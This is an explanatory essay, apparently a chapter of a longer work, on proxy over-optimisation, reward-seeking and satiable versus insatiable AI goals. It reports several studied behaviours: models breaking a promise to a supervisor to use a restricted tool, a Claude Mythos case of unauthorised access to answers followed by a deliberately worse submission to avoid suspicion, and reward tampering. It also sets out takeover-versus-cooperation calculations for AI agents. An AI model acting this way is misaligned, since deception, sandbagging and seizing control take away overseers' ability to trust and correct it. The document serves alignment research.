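The translation experiment shows the risk of relying on this signal alone. The reward also rose quickly and levelled off in that experiment, but the model had learned to answer in the wrong language. The two reward curves could look alike to a developer, who would have to read some of the translations to discover the problem. Reading them would reveal an error as obvious as the wrong language, but not changes too small for readers to notice.

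## What further optimisation costs in things the objective leaves out

A robot that keeps scrubbing a spotless floor uses time, electricity and cleaning products that could have gone to something else. If its score doesn't count those other uses, the robot will sacrifice them for a gain that nobody can see.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this worry mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and true utility, which corresponds to true quality here, rises whenever any attribute rises. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot pursues a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The only assumptions about the robot's behaviour are that it changes the world gradually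 and, in the long run, pushes the proxy as high as the resources allow.

They prove in their first theorem that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the world could not have been in its final state.

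The robot makes this swap only if it gains something, however little. The theorem assumes that the proxy always rises with the attributes it counts. The weight of dust removed fits that assumption until no dust is left, but the owner's approval stops rising sooner. After that, a robot seeking approval has no reason to take resources from elsewhere.

### A household with two attributes

Suppose that a household has 10 units of money a week. The robot spends x units on cleaning, and y units remain for everything else. The dirt left is e^(−x), the same curve as in the earlier cleaning example but with money in place of hours, and other spending has the same diminishing returns. True utility is

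U = (1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − e^(−y)), with x + y ≤ 10

A negative y means the household is in debt. The robot is scored only on the dust, and it starts by spending 1 unit.

| Spent on cleaning (x) | Dirt left | Left for everything else (y) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 9 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 5 | 1.99 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 2 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.0006% | −2 | −5.4 |
| 15 | 0.00003% | −5 | −146 |

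True utility rises until the robot spends 5 units, by which point the owner can no longer see any dirt. Spending the other 5 units adds 0.007 to the value of cleanliness and takes 0.993 from the value of everything else, about 150 times as much. If the robot can borrow, true utility keeps falling as the debt grows.

The main theorem gives the conditions for this kind of collapse. For any level of utility u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must either be infeasible or bring utility below u. Some ignored attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Optimising any proxy that leaves out at least one attribute will then eventually lower true utility below u, however low u is.

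Diminishing returns can be enough to make the set compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this under three conditions. Utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, each attribute always needs at least some minimum amount of resources per unit, and the utility from an extra unit of resources never increases and tends to zero. The household meets these conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a system that recommends online content, where the designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two of these the proxy counted.

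### Objections to the compactness condition

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any harm. In one example, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither attribute can fall below zero, and resources limit the world to states where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The set is compact, and maximising the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, where the lower limit on y prevents any further damage. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a gain if it started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4.

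The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. With such a function, every feasible state has utility of at least u when u is low enough, and the set of feasible states is unbounded because the condition ignores the attributes' minimum values. Yet a household for which bankruptcy is the worst possible outcome would still suffer if a robot spent all the household's money on cleaning. Changing the scale on which we measure utility can also make the condition fail without changing which states people prefer.

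Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds when at least one ignored attribute is above its minimum now and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that maximising the proxy leaves people worse off than they started. The household meets it even if it can't borrow, because it starts with a utility of 1.63 and no state with y at 0 has a utility above 1.00.

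This is a more convincing account of the harm, and it doesn't require unlimited losses. Like the other version, though, it describes only where optimisation ends up, not how long the decline takes. A robot that runs for an afternoon might never reach that point.

Including every attribute in the objective isn't enough to prevent the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. If it trades them off differently from its owners, it might serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. They prove that such objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

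Another of their results suggests that people's indifference between excellent outcomes offers some protection. Suppose the world has 1,000 possible states and people consider none of them perfect. An agent that disagrees with people about a single state could give the worst state its highest score and aim for it. If people consider 200 states perfect and don't value all the others equally, the agent has to disagree about at least 201 states before its objective guarantees the worst outcome. With fewer disagreements, it could still reach the worst state if that state tied with a perfect one for the top score.

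### A gain on one image score and a loss on another

When Ba and colleagues trained an image generator on the CLIP score alone for the 400 steps described earlier, that score rose 7.27% and the preference score HP fell 4.38%. The trade-off got worse as training went on. HP lost about 0.3 percentage points for each point that CLIP gained between steps 200 and 300, and 4.8 between steps 300 and 400.

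The fall in HP is larger than it looks as a percentage. HP fell by about 0.034, whereas in another of their training runs the HP scores of different pictures for the same prompt had a standard deviation of only about 0.001. However, a fourth score, ICT, rose 6.16% during the CLIP training, and it predicts people's choices about as well as HP does. Ba and colleagues group ICT with CLIP as a measure of how well a picture matches its description. The training may therefore have improved one thing people value at the expense of another, but without human ratings of these pictures we can't tell how people would have judged them overall.

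Ba and colleagues blame this kind of failure partly on differences between prompts. Each prompt has a ceiling, which is the highest score that any acceptable picture for it can get. They generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the ranges of scores differed. Many training methods nevertheless use the same target for every prompt, by minimising

loss = C − weighted sum of the scores

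where C is a constant. Suppose that the best acceptable picture scores 0.25 for one prompt and 0.35 for another, and that C is 0.35. The first prompt can get closer to the target than 0.25 only with an unacceptable picture, such as one whose flaws happen to please the scorer.

The basic problem is that the loss keeps falling as the score rises, and some prompts run out of real improvements sooner than others. The constant C can't be the cause, because the gradient of the loss is the same for any value of C.

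Ba and colleagues' tests also give only limited support to the idea that ceilings are the main cause. Two simple methods that set targets from each prompt's own ceilings improved both ICT and HP on 29.8% and 28.3% of pictures respectively, compared with 29.5% for the best mixture of scores with a global target. Their full method reached 48.0%, but it also drops unreliable scores and matches groups of pictures to the best combinations of scores found for each prompt.

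### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

The household robot could do serious damage only if it had access to a lot of money. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent with no such limits on its competence. A designer gives the agent a fixed proxy that scores outcomes rather than actions. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the plan with the highest expected proxy score, even if the next best plan scores almost as high.

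Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an expected result below a safety threshold that lies between two baselines. One is the best result from a plan chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the best result from an agent that understands its environment perfectly but pursues an objective unrelated to what people want. They expect this to be far worse, because such an agent could rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

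The theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a safe proxy must contain:

bits needed ≥ D / a

Here a is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. D is a KL divergence:

D = V × log₂(V / W) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V) / (1 − W))

V is the safety threshold, and W is slightly above the value of pursuing an unrelated objective (its mean plus half a standard deviation).

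In a simplified case, there are a million possible menus of outcomes, only one of which will turn out to be available. The designer doesn't know which, and the agent will pick whatever the proxy scores highest on the menu it gets. To be reasonably safe, the proxy must give the top score to a good outcome on a large share of the menus. If good outcomes are rare, picking one out takes several bits of information for each menu.

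With V at 0.5 and W at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is far less than the data used to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure for an agent that maintains a company's software, suggesting that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to pick one out.

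In this model, an outcome is a complete record of what the agent will observe. No agent could reliably bring about one exact record, so *a* may well be far smaller than one in a million. The result then depends mainly on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about another that differs by a single pixel. In real preferences, similar outcomes have related values, and reward models rely on this.

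A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes that all have the same value, where *a* is now the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that *a* could still be tiny, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If one group consisted of every future in which the power grid keeps working, a capable agent could almost always reach one of them, so *a* would be close to 1 and the minimum would fall to a few bits.

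The proof also requires that people's preferences be unrelated to what the agent can achieve, and that the designer fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the objective could be much easier to specify if it were updated as the agent acts. They also note that a model whose parameters no longer change after training does not explicitly maximise such an objective, though it might behave as if it did.

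A further result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents with limited capabilities. The agent now chooses a distribution over plans, P, to maximise

λ × expected proxy score − KL(P, P₀)

where P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed plans and λ sets how hard the agent optimises. This has the same form as the usual training objective for language models, with λ equal to 1/β. For any amount of information about preferences, however small, there is some proxy and some value of λ for which the agent does better than the uninformed baseline. The proof requires only that some of the plans in P₀ sometimes turn out to be better than others.

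In their model, an objective that would be disastrous for an unlimited agent can be useful to a limited one. But the theorem doesn't include a way for a developer to find the right λ, and the guaranteed improvement could be very small. It also doesn't show that every proxy has a safe and useful setting.

### Whether the loss stays small

If the leftover effort is small, penalised or reversible, the harm may be small too. The household example partly supports this. Spending one unit too many on cleaning lowers true utility by only 0.007, because near the best balance an extra unit is worth almost as much in one use as in the other. Three units too many lower it by 0.12, and five by 0.99. A robot with a fixed cleaning budget of 6 units would therefore do little harm. But the loss depends on how much the robot can take from other uses, and its tiny gains don't limit that amount.

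A penalty on spending helps only if it is large enough in the robot's objective. With a penalty of 0.01 per unit spent, the household ends up within 0.001 of its best possible utility, but with a penalty of 0.0001, it loses 0.44.

An agent might also care somewhat about what its score omits. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that has a fixed amount of effort and is motivated partly by the score and partly by the true objective. They prove that the unscored aspects of its work never get more effort than they should, and usually get less. Suppose that two aspects matter equally, the score gives the first its proper weight and ignores the second, and quality grows with the square root of effort. If the score supplies half the agent's motivation, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the scored aspect, and total quality is 5% below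 the best possible. If the score supplies 90%, the figures are 99% and 23%.

The loss is smaller still when effort on one aspect also improves another. Wang and Huang give the example of careful reasoning, which can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. The agent will still neglect any unscored aspect that doesn't fully benefit in this way.

Being able to return to an earlier version can make a large difference if someone notices the problem in time. Ba and colleagues also report results from the best saved version of each generator. The one trained only on CLIP scored 5.4% higher on CLIP than the original model and only 0.04% lower on HP. They tested it on a different set of prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from step 400, but they suggest that stopping earlier avoided nearly all the damage.

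Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular correction can work in theory for agents that act in the world. At each check, a person gives the robot a new proxy containing the attributes that currently offer the most utility per unit of resources. True utility then rises as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world only slightly between checks. Neth objects that this requires people to measure the same attributes that made a proxy necessary. He suggests the more modest rule of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse.

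Even that rule works only if people notice the decline. The household would probably notice an empty bank account, although it couldn't see the improvement in the floor. But if each week's cleaning wears away too little varnish to see, the owner might not notice the loss until they see an old photograph of the floor, and stopping the robot then would not restore the varnish.

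## Whether an agent that has reached its goal has reason to go on

The household robot kept spending money on cleaning because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that it pursues its score. Training doesn't guarantee that an agent will do this, and whether it continues once the work is good enough depends on what it has learned to pursue.

### Whether trained agents pursue their reward

Alex Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward will generally not be a trained agent's main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. In his example, a person eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby".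 Most of those thoughts were about pizza and friends, so the person comes to care more about pizza and friends than about reward.

Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later work out what the button does, but training has never strengthened thoughts of pressing it. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason not to press the button, since doing so could make it care about buttons instead.

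Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward, even though it selects agents that get a lot of it. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, yet people do not mainly aim at that. Selection also favours anything that reliably accompanies reward, as in the mazes where every door was red. Some theorems show that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but their conditions include trying every action. Turner notes that if these conditions held for people, anyone would eventually cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. Real learners don't explore every possible action, and a robot that did would soon destroy itself.

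If Turner is right, the point where the reward stops rising doesn't determine when a trained agent stops working. Suppose developers train a cleaning robot on its owner's approval. For most of its training, removing dust won approval, so the robot may have learned to remove any dust its sensors detect. It would then keep cleaning a room that already looks spotless, although this earns it nothing. It could instead have learned to stop whenever a room looks tidy.

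Turner limits his argument to methods such as PPO, in which the reward directly adjusts the network that chooses actions. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans for the most reward, would seize control of its reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern thinks such exceptions are much more common, with reward being the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The dispute is partly about words, since an algorithm can increase reward while the policy it produces aims at something else.

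Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he assumed that an agent early in training has no concept of reward, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. But language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning starts. In a later post, Turner accepts that this makes reward-seeking more likely, and adds that models may also learn the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimiser.

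Turner also argues that "reward hacking" by language models isn't a counterexample. A model that writes the expected test answers into its program has found an unintended way to do the task, which differs from increasing a reward signal for its own sake. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude towards tampering with its reward function, the model tampered in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But a model can care about its reward without tampering. As he says, it might choose ordinary actions because they score well, and researchers had no reliable test for such motives.

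### Models that follow the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test that comes closer. They changed what a model believed about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

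The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The conflict matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume the developers shared it and follow it for their sake.

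In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise, with about 300 trials per figure.

| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Most of the change therefore came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model far more honest.

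The researchers also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader during training, while its preferences among the other parties changed much less. In a separate check, a model trained to cheat on tests followed the grader much more than the original model did, with an average shift of 86 percentage points compared with 33.

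*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, gives a simple example. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray data in the request suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend heavily on what it thinks the grader rewards, but they don't meet Turner's conditions for proving his prediction wrong. He requires a system that reliably chooses more reward over finishing a task and also tries to influence the reward signal. The o3 models broke a promise to finish a task, and they didn't try to influence the signal. The test also can't distinguish a model that values high scores for their own sake from one that wants them for another reason, such as to avoid being retrained.

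Such a model has a reason to improve its work only while it expects the score to rise. A cleaning robot of this kind would stop once its owner could see no more dust if it expected a person to judge the room, and keep cleaning if it expected a machine to weigh the dust, even if that expectation was wrong. Such a model may also have a reason to do worse. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score would have looked suspicious.

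### One insatiable goal among many

In the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would probably never be satisfied, whatever its goals. They begin with the human need for oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile it. Getting enough oxygen is a satiable goal, meaning that an agent can meet it fully, after which more effort or resources add nothing. Making the world better is not satiable, because there is nearly always something left to improve.

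Their first argument is that adding a satiable goal to an insatiable one gives an insatiable whole. Suppose that an agent has 100 goals and that one unit of resources fully satisfies 99 of them. The remaining goal adds

w × ln(1 + y)

to its total satisfaction, where y is the amount of further resources it uses and w is the weight of that goal. The next small amount of resources adds satisfaction at a rate of w / (1 + y), which keeps falling but never reaches zero. If the agent has no other use for resources, it will take all it can get, even if w is one in a million.

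If each unit it uses lowers the agent's utility by c, the agent stops when w / (1 + y) equals c, which gives y = w/c − 1. If w is 0.001, the agent never starts on the last goal when c is 0.01, but uses 99 units on it when c is 0.00001.

As with the cleaning robot, a downside of further work matters only if the agent cares about it. People weigh an hour's work partly against what else they could have done with the hour. An agent whose other goals are all satisfied has nothing else to do with it, so the argument for continuing is stronger than it first appears. The agent would have a reason to stop only if it disliked effort or if continuing put something it already has at risk.

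Yudkowsky and Soares add that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that one of them can't be satisfied. If each goal had an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance of having at least one insatiable goal would be 64% for an agent with 20 goals and 99.4% for an agent with 100. But goals that come from the same training may not be independent. If training produces an agent that cares only about its current task, all its goals could end with that task, however many it has.

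Goals of this kind are plausible. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode, which is a single attempt at a task. Such an agent has no reason to prepare for anything that happens afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a single longer-lasting goal would restore their argument. A time limit also doesn't limit resources, so an agent that cares only about this afternoon might still use every computer it can reach.

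### How much certainty is worth buying

The second argument concerns an agent that can never be sure it has succeeded. Suppose an agent cares only about whether a particular car is red, and values a red car at 1 and any other outcome at 0. It is 99% sure that the car is red. It can check again, and repaint the car if necessary, which cuts its doubt from 1% to 0.1%.

| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain |
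|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.1% | 0.009 |
| Second | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0009 |
| Third | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.00009 |

If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, the agent checks once and stops, because the second check would gain only 0.0009. It checks four times if the penalty is a millionth, seven times if it is a billionth, and never stops if there is no penalty.

All the possible checks together are worth only 0.01 to the agent, a hundredth of the value of a red car. Building a power station to run better cameras would make sense only if the whole project reduced the agent's utility by less than that. The argument therefore works only if effort barely reduces the agent's utility.

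Risk can stop the agent even when it has no reason to save effort. Once it is 99.99% sure that it has reached its goal, more certainty can gain it at most 0.0001. Suppose it could seize a factory to build better sensors, but with a 0.1% chance that people respond by shutting it down and painting the car blue. The expected loss is about 0.001, ten times the most it could gain, so the agent should leave the factory alone. It might still look at the car all day, since looking is safe.

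Repeated checks also tend to become less useful. After the agent has looked through the same camera several times, most of its remaining doubt is about whether the camera works, and another look does little to reduce it. The agent would need a different camera or an independent way to test the first one. Depending on how difficult that is, it might give up or start a larger project.

Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They could reply that a more capable system would find each check easier and each bold plan safer. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how capable the agent is and on what it counts as a drawback. An ordinary cleaning robot that gave even slight weight to its time would stop checking fairly soon.

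### Defending a finished result

Yudkowsky and Soares's third argument is that an agent might want to protect something until the end of time. It would then have a use for all the resources it could gather, if only to build defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now.

This argument applies even if effort has a significant downside for the agent. Suppose that each year in which the car is red is worth 1 to the agent, and that each year brings a fixed chance h of losing the car for good. The expected number of red years is then 1/h. The table compares this with the total for an agent that discounts the future by 5% a year, so that each year counts for 95% as much as the one before. That total is 1 / (1 − 0.95 × (1 − h)).

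| Yearly chance of losing the car | Value without discounting | Value with 5% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 16.8 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19.6 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 20.0 |

Without discounting, the first tenfold improvement in the defences is worth 900 and the second is worth 9,000. Because the gains grow, subtracting a fixed amount for each improvement would never stop the agent. With discounting, the same improvements are worth 2.8 and 0.3, and even a perfect defence could not bring the total above 20.

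Discounting weakens the argument a great deal. If the agent discounts the future at 5% a year, the first hundred years contain more than 99% of the value of a permanently red car, and aliens a million years away hardly matter. But an agent could still do plenty of damage in a hundred years. If the agent really gave up nothing by making an effort, even a minute gain in the distant future would be worth having. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also works if the agent has just one goal that it does not discount.

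The exact goal matters at least as much. An agent that wants to have painted the car red is finished when the paint is dry, but one that wants the car to be red still has reason to keep it from changing color. Both would usually get the same reward in training, so a developer might not know which one it had produced.

An agent might also prefer to do less work, which would give it a reason not to add more checks and defences. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that such an agent can avoid work in unwelcome ways, for example by building a second machine without that preference and leaving the job to it. Researchers have studied how to build satisficers, which accept any option above a set standard, and other agents that are lazy by design.

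Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent that could be fully satisfied could still be dangerous. It might need a whole solar system to be satisfied, or treat people as a threat because they could build a rival AI. It might also ruin the Earth while gathering the resources it needs, because it starts here. These points concern what an agent might do before it has enough, so they add no reason for it to continue afterwards.

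### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, another post from 2026, offers a more hopeful view of what AIs might want. It suggests that many unintended preferences could be fully satisfied with very few resources. If an AI wants a grader to give it a high score, its developers can give it one. Some AIs might want the score to lead to a training update, but the developers could make that update to a copy of the model and never use the copy.

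The post compares such preferences to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, but it is compatible with being a good person as long as there is enough to eat. Most people would lie or steal if that were their only way to get food, so stable societies try to make sure that it isn't. Similarly, an AI with an easily satisfied preference becomes dangerous when undermining its developers is the best way to satisfy it.

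The proposed procedure measures how large a payment would be enough. Developers offer the AI a choice between two options:

- a guaranteed payment S, possibly with a small bonus for good work
- a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise a neutral outcome, such as no payment

They adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two. They then give it S after every task unless they catch it undermining their control.

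To see what this achieves, give the neutral outcome a value of 0 and the thing the AI wants most a value of 1. Leaving the bonus aside, S is then worth 0.99. If the AI believes with probability q that the developers will keep their promise, cooperating is worth 0.99 × q. An attempt to take control that succeeds with probability p is worth p, assuming that failure leaves it with nothing. The AI therefore has a reason to rebel only if

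p > 0.99 × q

If q is 90%, the agent would need a chance of success above 89%. If q is 50%, a chance just under 50% would be enough, so the scheme depends on developers having a record of keeping their word.

A satiated AI might also do less work, because if it is already getting 0.99 of what it wants, a perfect result adds only 0.01. Redwood Research suggests that the desire for reward may be what keeps a model trying after its code has failed the tests for the tenth time. In theory, a pure reward-seeker would work just as hard for the last 0.01, but that again assumes it doesn't mind effort. An AI that also liked to finish quickly might stop early.

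The post concludes that an AI that slackens when developers reward it in advance probably doesn't pursue every small gain ruthlessly, so it is also less likely to seize control for the sake of one. Developers could test this before relying on an AI, and the result would bear on Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument. If developers then trained the AI to work hard despite the advance reward, they might teach it to care intensely about the last 0.01 and undo the satiation.

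Giving an AI its reward in advance could also improve work that nobody can check. An AI that works for its score has little reason to improve anything its grader cannot see. In the same way, a hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but is less reliable when it is out of sight or can find food elsewhere. Redwood Research hopes that once an AI has its reward, other motives, such as a real wish to help, would have more influence. The AI might then keep improving its work beyond what people can perceive because the work matters to its users. This applies only if training has given the AI such a wish.

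One limit Redwood Research acknowledges in its proposal is that AIs may not reveal what they want. Its post describes two trials of the procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, which generally denied having preferences of its own. In one trial the model reluctantly chose a guaranteed donation to charity, and in the other it rejected both options. Two conversations are very little evidence, and the model had read a draft of the post beforehand.

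A more serious limit is that the AI may also have an ambitious goal. Satisfying its easily satisfied preferences could then leave it free to concentrate on the ambitious goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares's first argument suggests. But those preferences still give the AI something to lose. Suppose they account for 90% of what the AI values and an ambitious goal accounts for the other 10%. Cooperation gives the AI 0.9, a successful takeover gives it 1 and a failed one gives it 0, so it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. An AI with only the ambitious goal would gain nothing by cooperating and might attempt a takeover with almost any chance of success. An agent's preferences can therefore be insatiable as a whole while the satiable ones still determine what it does.

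That protection disappears if the AI is nearly certain to succeed, or mistakenly thinks it is. Redwood Research accepts that satiation would probably not restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, it describes fitness-seeking agents as notably safer in many ways than agents with a shared plan to control the world, partly because each copy cares about its own reward. It still considers them a substantial concern.

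### Whether language models can hold a quantity at a target

These arguments concern ideal agents that weigh every gain against what it takes to achieve, and language models may behave differently. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, would keep a quantity near a target or go on raising it. There were four tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. At each step, the model was given the current state as text, chose how much to consume or harvest, and received a reward.

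Two of the tasks resembled how the body controls its temperature. The model had to keep a level close to 100 while random changes moved it up or down by a few points. The model could raise the level by consuming more, but if the level was too high, the model could only wait. The reward fell if the level moved too far above or below 100.

With one level to control, both models mostly succeeded. With two independent levels, both models sometimes pushed one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o-mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps. It then began adding to the second level when that level was already too high, and the level finished 227 points above its target. In another run, it added 15 points to one level, then 20, then 25 over three consecutive steps, and was adding 325 by step 99. That level ended almost 11,000 points above its target.

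In a third task, the model divided up to ten units a step between two goals, each of which brought smaller rewards as its total grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with fairly even splits, then gave all ten units to the first goal from step 11 on, ending with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models to balance the goals improved their performance, but some runs still failed. The fourth task, harvesting a resource that grows back, produced milder errors. GPT-4o-mini tended to harvest too little, and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much.

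Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the models' worst failures to "runaway optimisers", the insatiable agents described in theoretical arguments. The resemblance may be superficial, because the models were lowering the reward they had been told about. An agent trying to maximise that reward would have stopped at the target.

They also suggest a simpler explanation, that a language model may continue the pattern of its own recent answers and lose track of the instructions. The steadily growing additions fit this well. At one point GPT-4o-mini added 80 points, spent a step on the other level, then continued with 85, as though it were completing a list of numbers. The abstract of a later revision of *BioBlue* makes this the main hypothesis, but says it is still unclear why the failures occur only when there are several objectives.

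It is also hard to tell how common the failures were, because Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta's *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* gives examples but no overall failure rates. The researchers explain that averaging would hide the patterns, since each run fails at a different step and may favour a different objective. Some runs succeeded to the end. A follow-up plan, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, proposes a common measure of such failures and further tests of when models switch into them. Both models tested date from 2024, and much stronger ones may do better.

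*SimulCost* (2026) provides a more practical test, in which language models choose the settings for physics simulations. The models aim for convergence, the point at which a finer simulation would take more computation but barely change the answer. They are told that every attempt adds to the total computation. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that some reached convergence early but kept searching for an "optimal solution", while others chose settings far finer than the task required. Some models stopped as soon as they reached convergence and missed settings that would have worked with less computation.

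*SimulCost* treats the continued searching as a misunderstanding of the instructions, and that may be all it was. The searching doesn't show that the models had an insatiable goal. But the models knew that each attempt used resources, and some still gave this too little weight to stop when the answer was good enough.

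## Agents designed to stop at good enough

An agent that always prefers a slightly better result stops only when something else outweighs the improvement. Researchers have proposed agents that don't look for the best result. The oldest of these proposals comes from economics and was meant to describe people.

### Satisficing and two rules that resemble it

Standard economic theory assumed that people know their options, rank all the outcomes and pick the best. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), found no evidence that anyone does this in a complicated situation. He suggested that people often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and take the first satisfactory option they find. For example, someone selling a house might accept the first offer above $15,000. Simon soon named this satisficing.

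Simon argued that a seller might accept $16,000, even though $25,000 would be better, because offers often come one at a time and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. Looking for a good option also takes far less work than looking for the best one. Simon estimated that there are about 10^24 possible sequences of 16 moves from the middle of a chess game. By searching only for a clearly winning line, he could choose a move in each of two test positions after examining fewer than 100 sequences.

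Two other rules are easy to confuse with satisficing. One is to maximise a capped utility, so that nothing above a set level adds value. The other is to maximise the result minus the cost of searching for it. To see the difference, suppose a seller receives four offers on successive days and gets nothing if the sale fails.

| Day | Price | Chance the sale goes through | Expected price | Expected price, capped at $15,000 | Expected price minus $1,000 per day of waiting |
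|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,000 | 100% | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | 80% | $16,000 | $12,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | $16,000 | 100% | $16,000 | $15,000 | $14,000 |
| 4 | $25,000 | 100% | $25,000 | $15,000 | $22,000 |

A satisficer that requires an expected price of $15,000 accepts the offer on day 2 without seeing the later ones. A seller with a capped utility rejects that offer because it risks losing the sale for an extra $5,000 that the seller doesn't value. This seller is indifferent between the offers on days 3 and 4. A seller who subtracts the cost of waiting, and can foresee the offers, waits for day 4. If waiting cost $5,000 a day, the same seller would accept $14,000 on day 1, which is less than the satisficer would take.

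Simon showed that when a seller can't foresee offers, the best minimum price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. Calculating that price takes nearly complete information about the probabilities of future offers. He thought that people usually lack this information and so need a simpler rule.

The dust-counting robot works longer as its time gets cheaper, whereas a satisficer with a fixed standard stops at the same point. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, describes a similar difference between two people. Mary wants as much of a good thing as she can get but sometimes settles for less, for example because the better option would violate someone's rights. Suzy settles for less because a good enough amount is all she wants. If the drawback disappears, Mary will take the better option, but Suzy need not. Tucker finds that philosophers who defend satisficing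 nearly always defend choices like Mary's. He knows of no good argument that Suzy's choices are reasonable, though he rejects the three main objections to them. An AI that resembled Mary would keep improving its work if further effort had no drawback.

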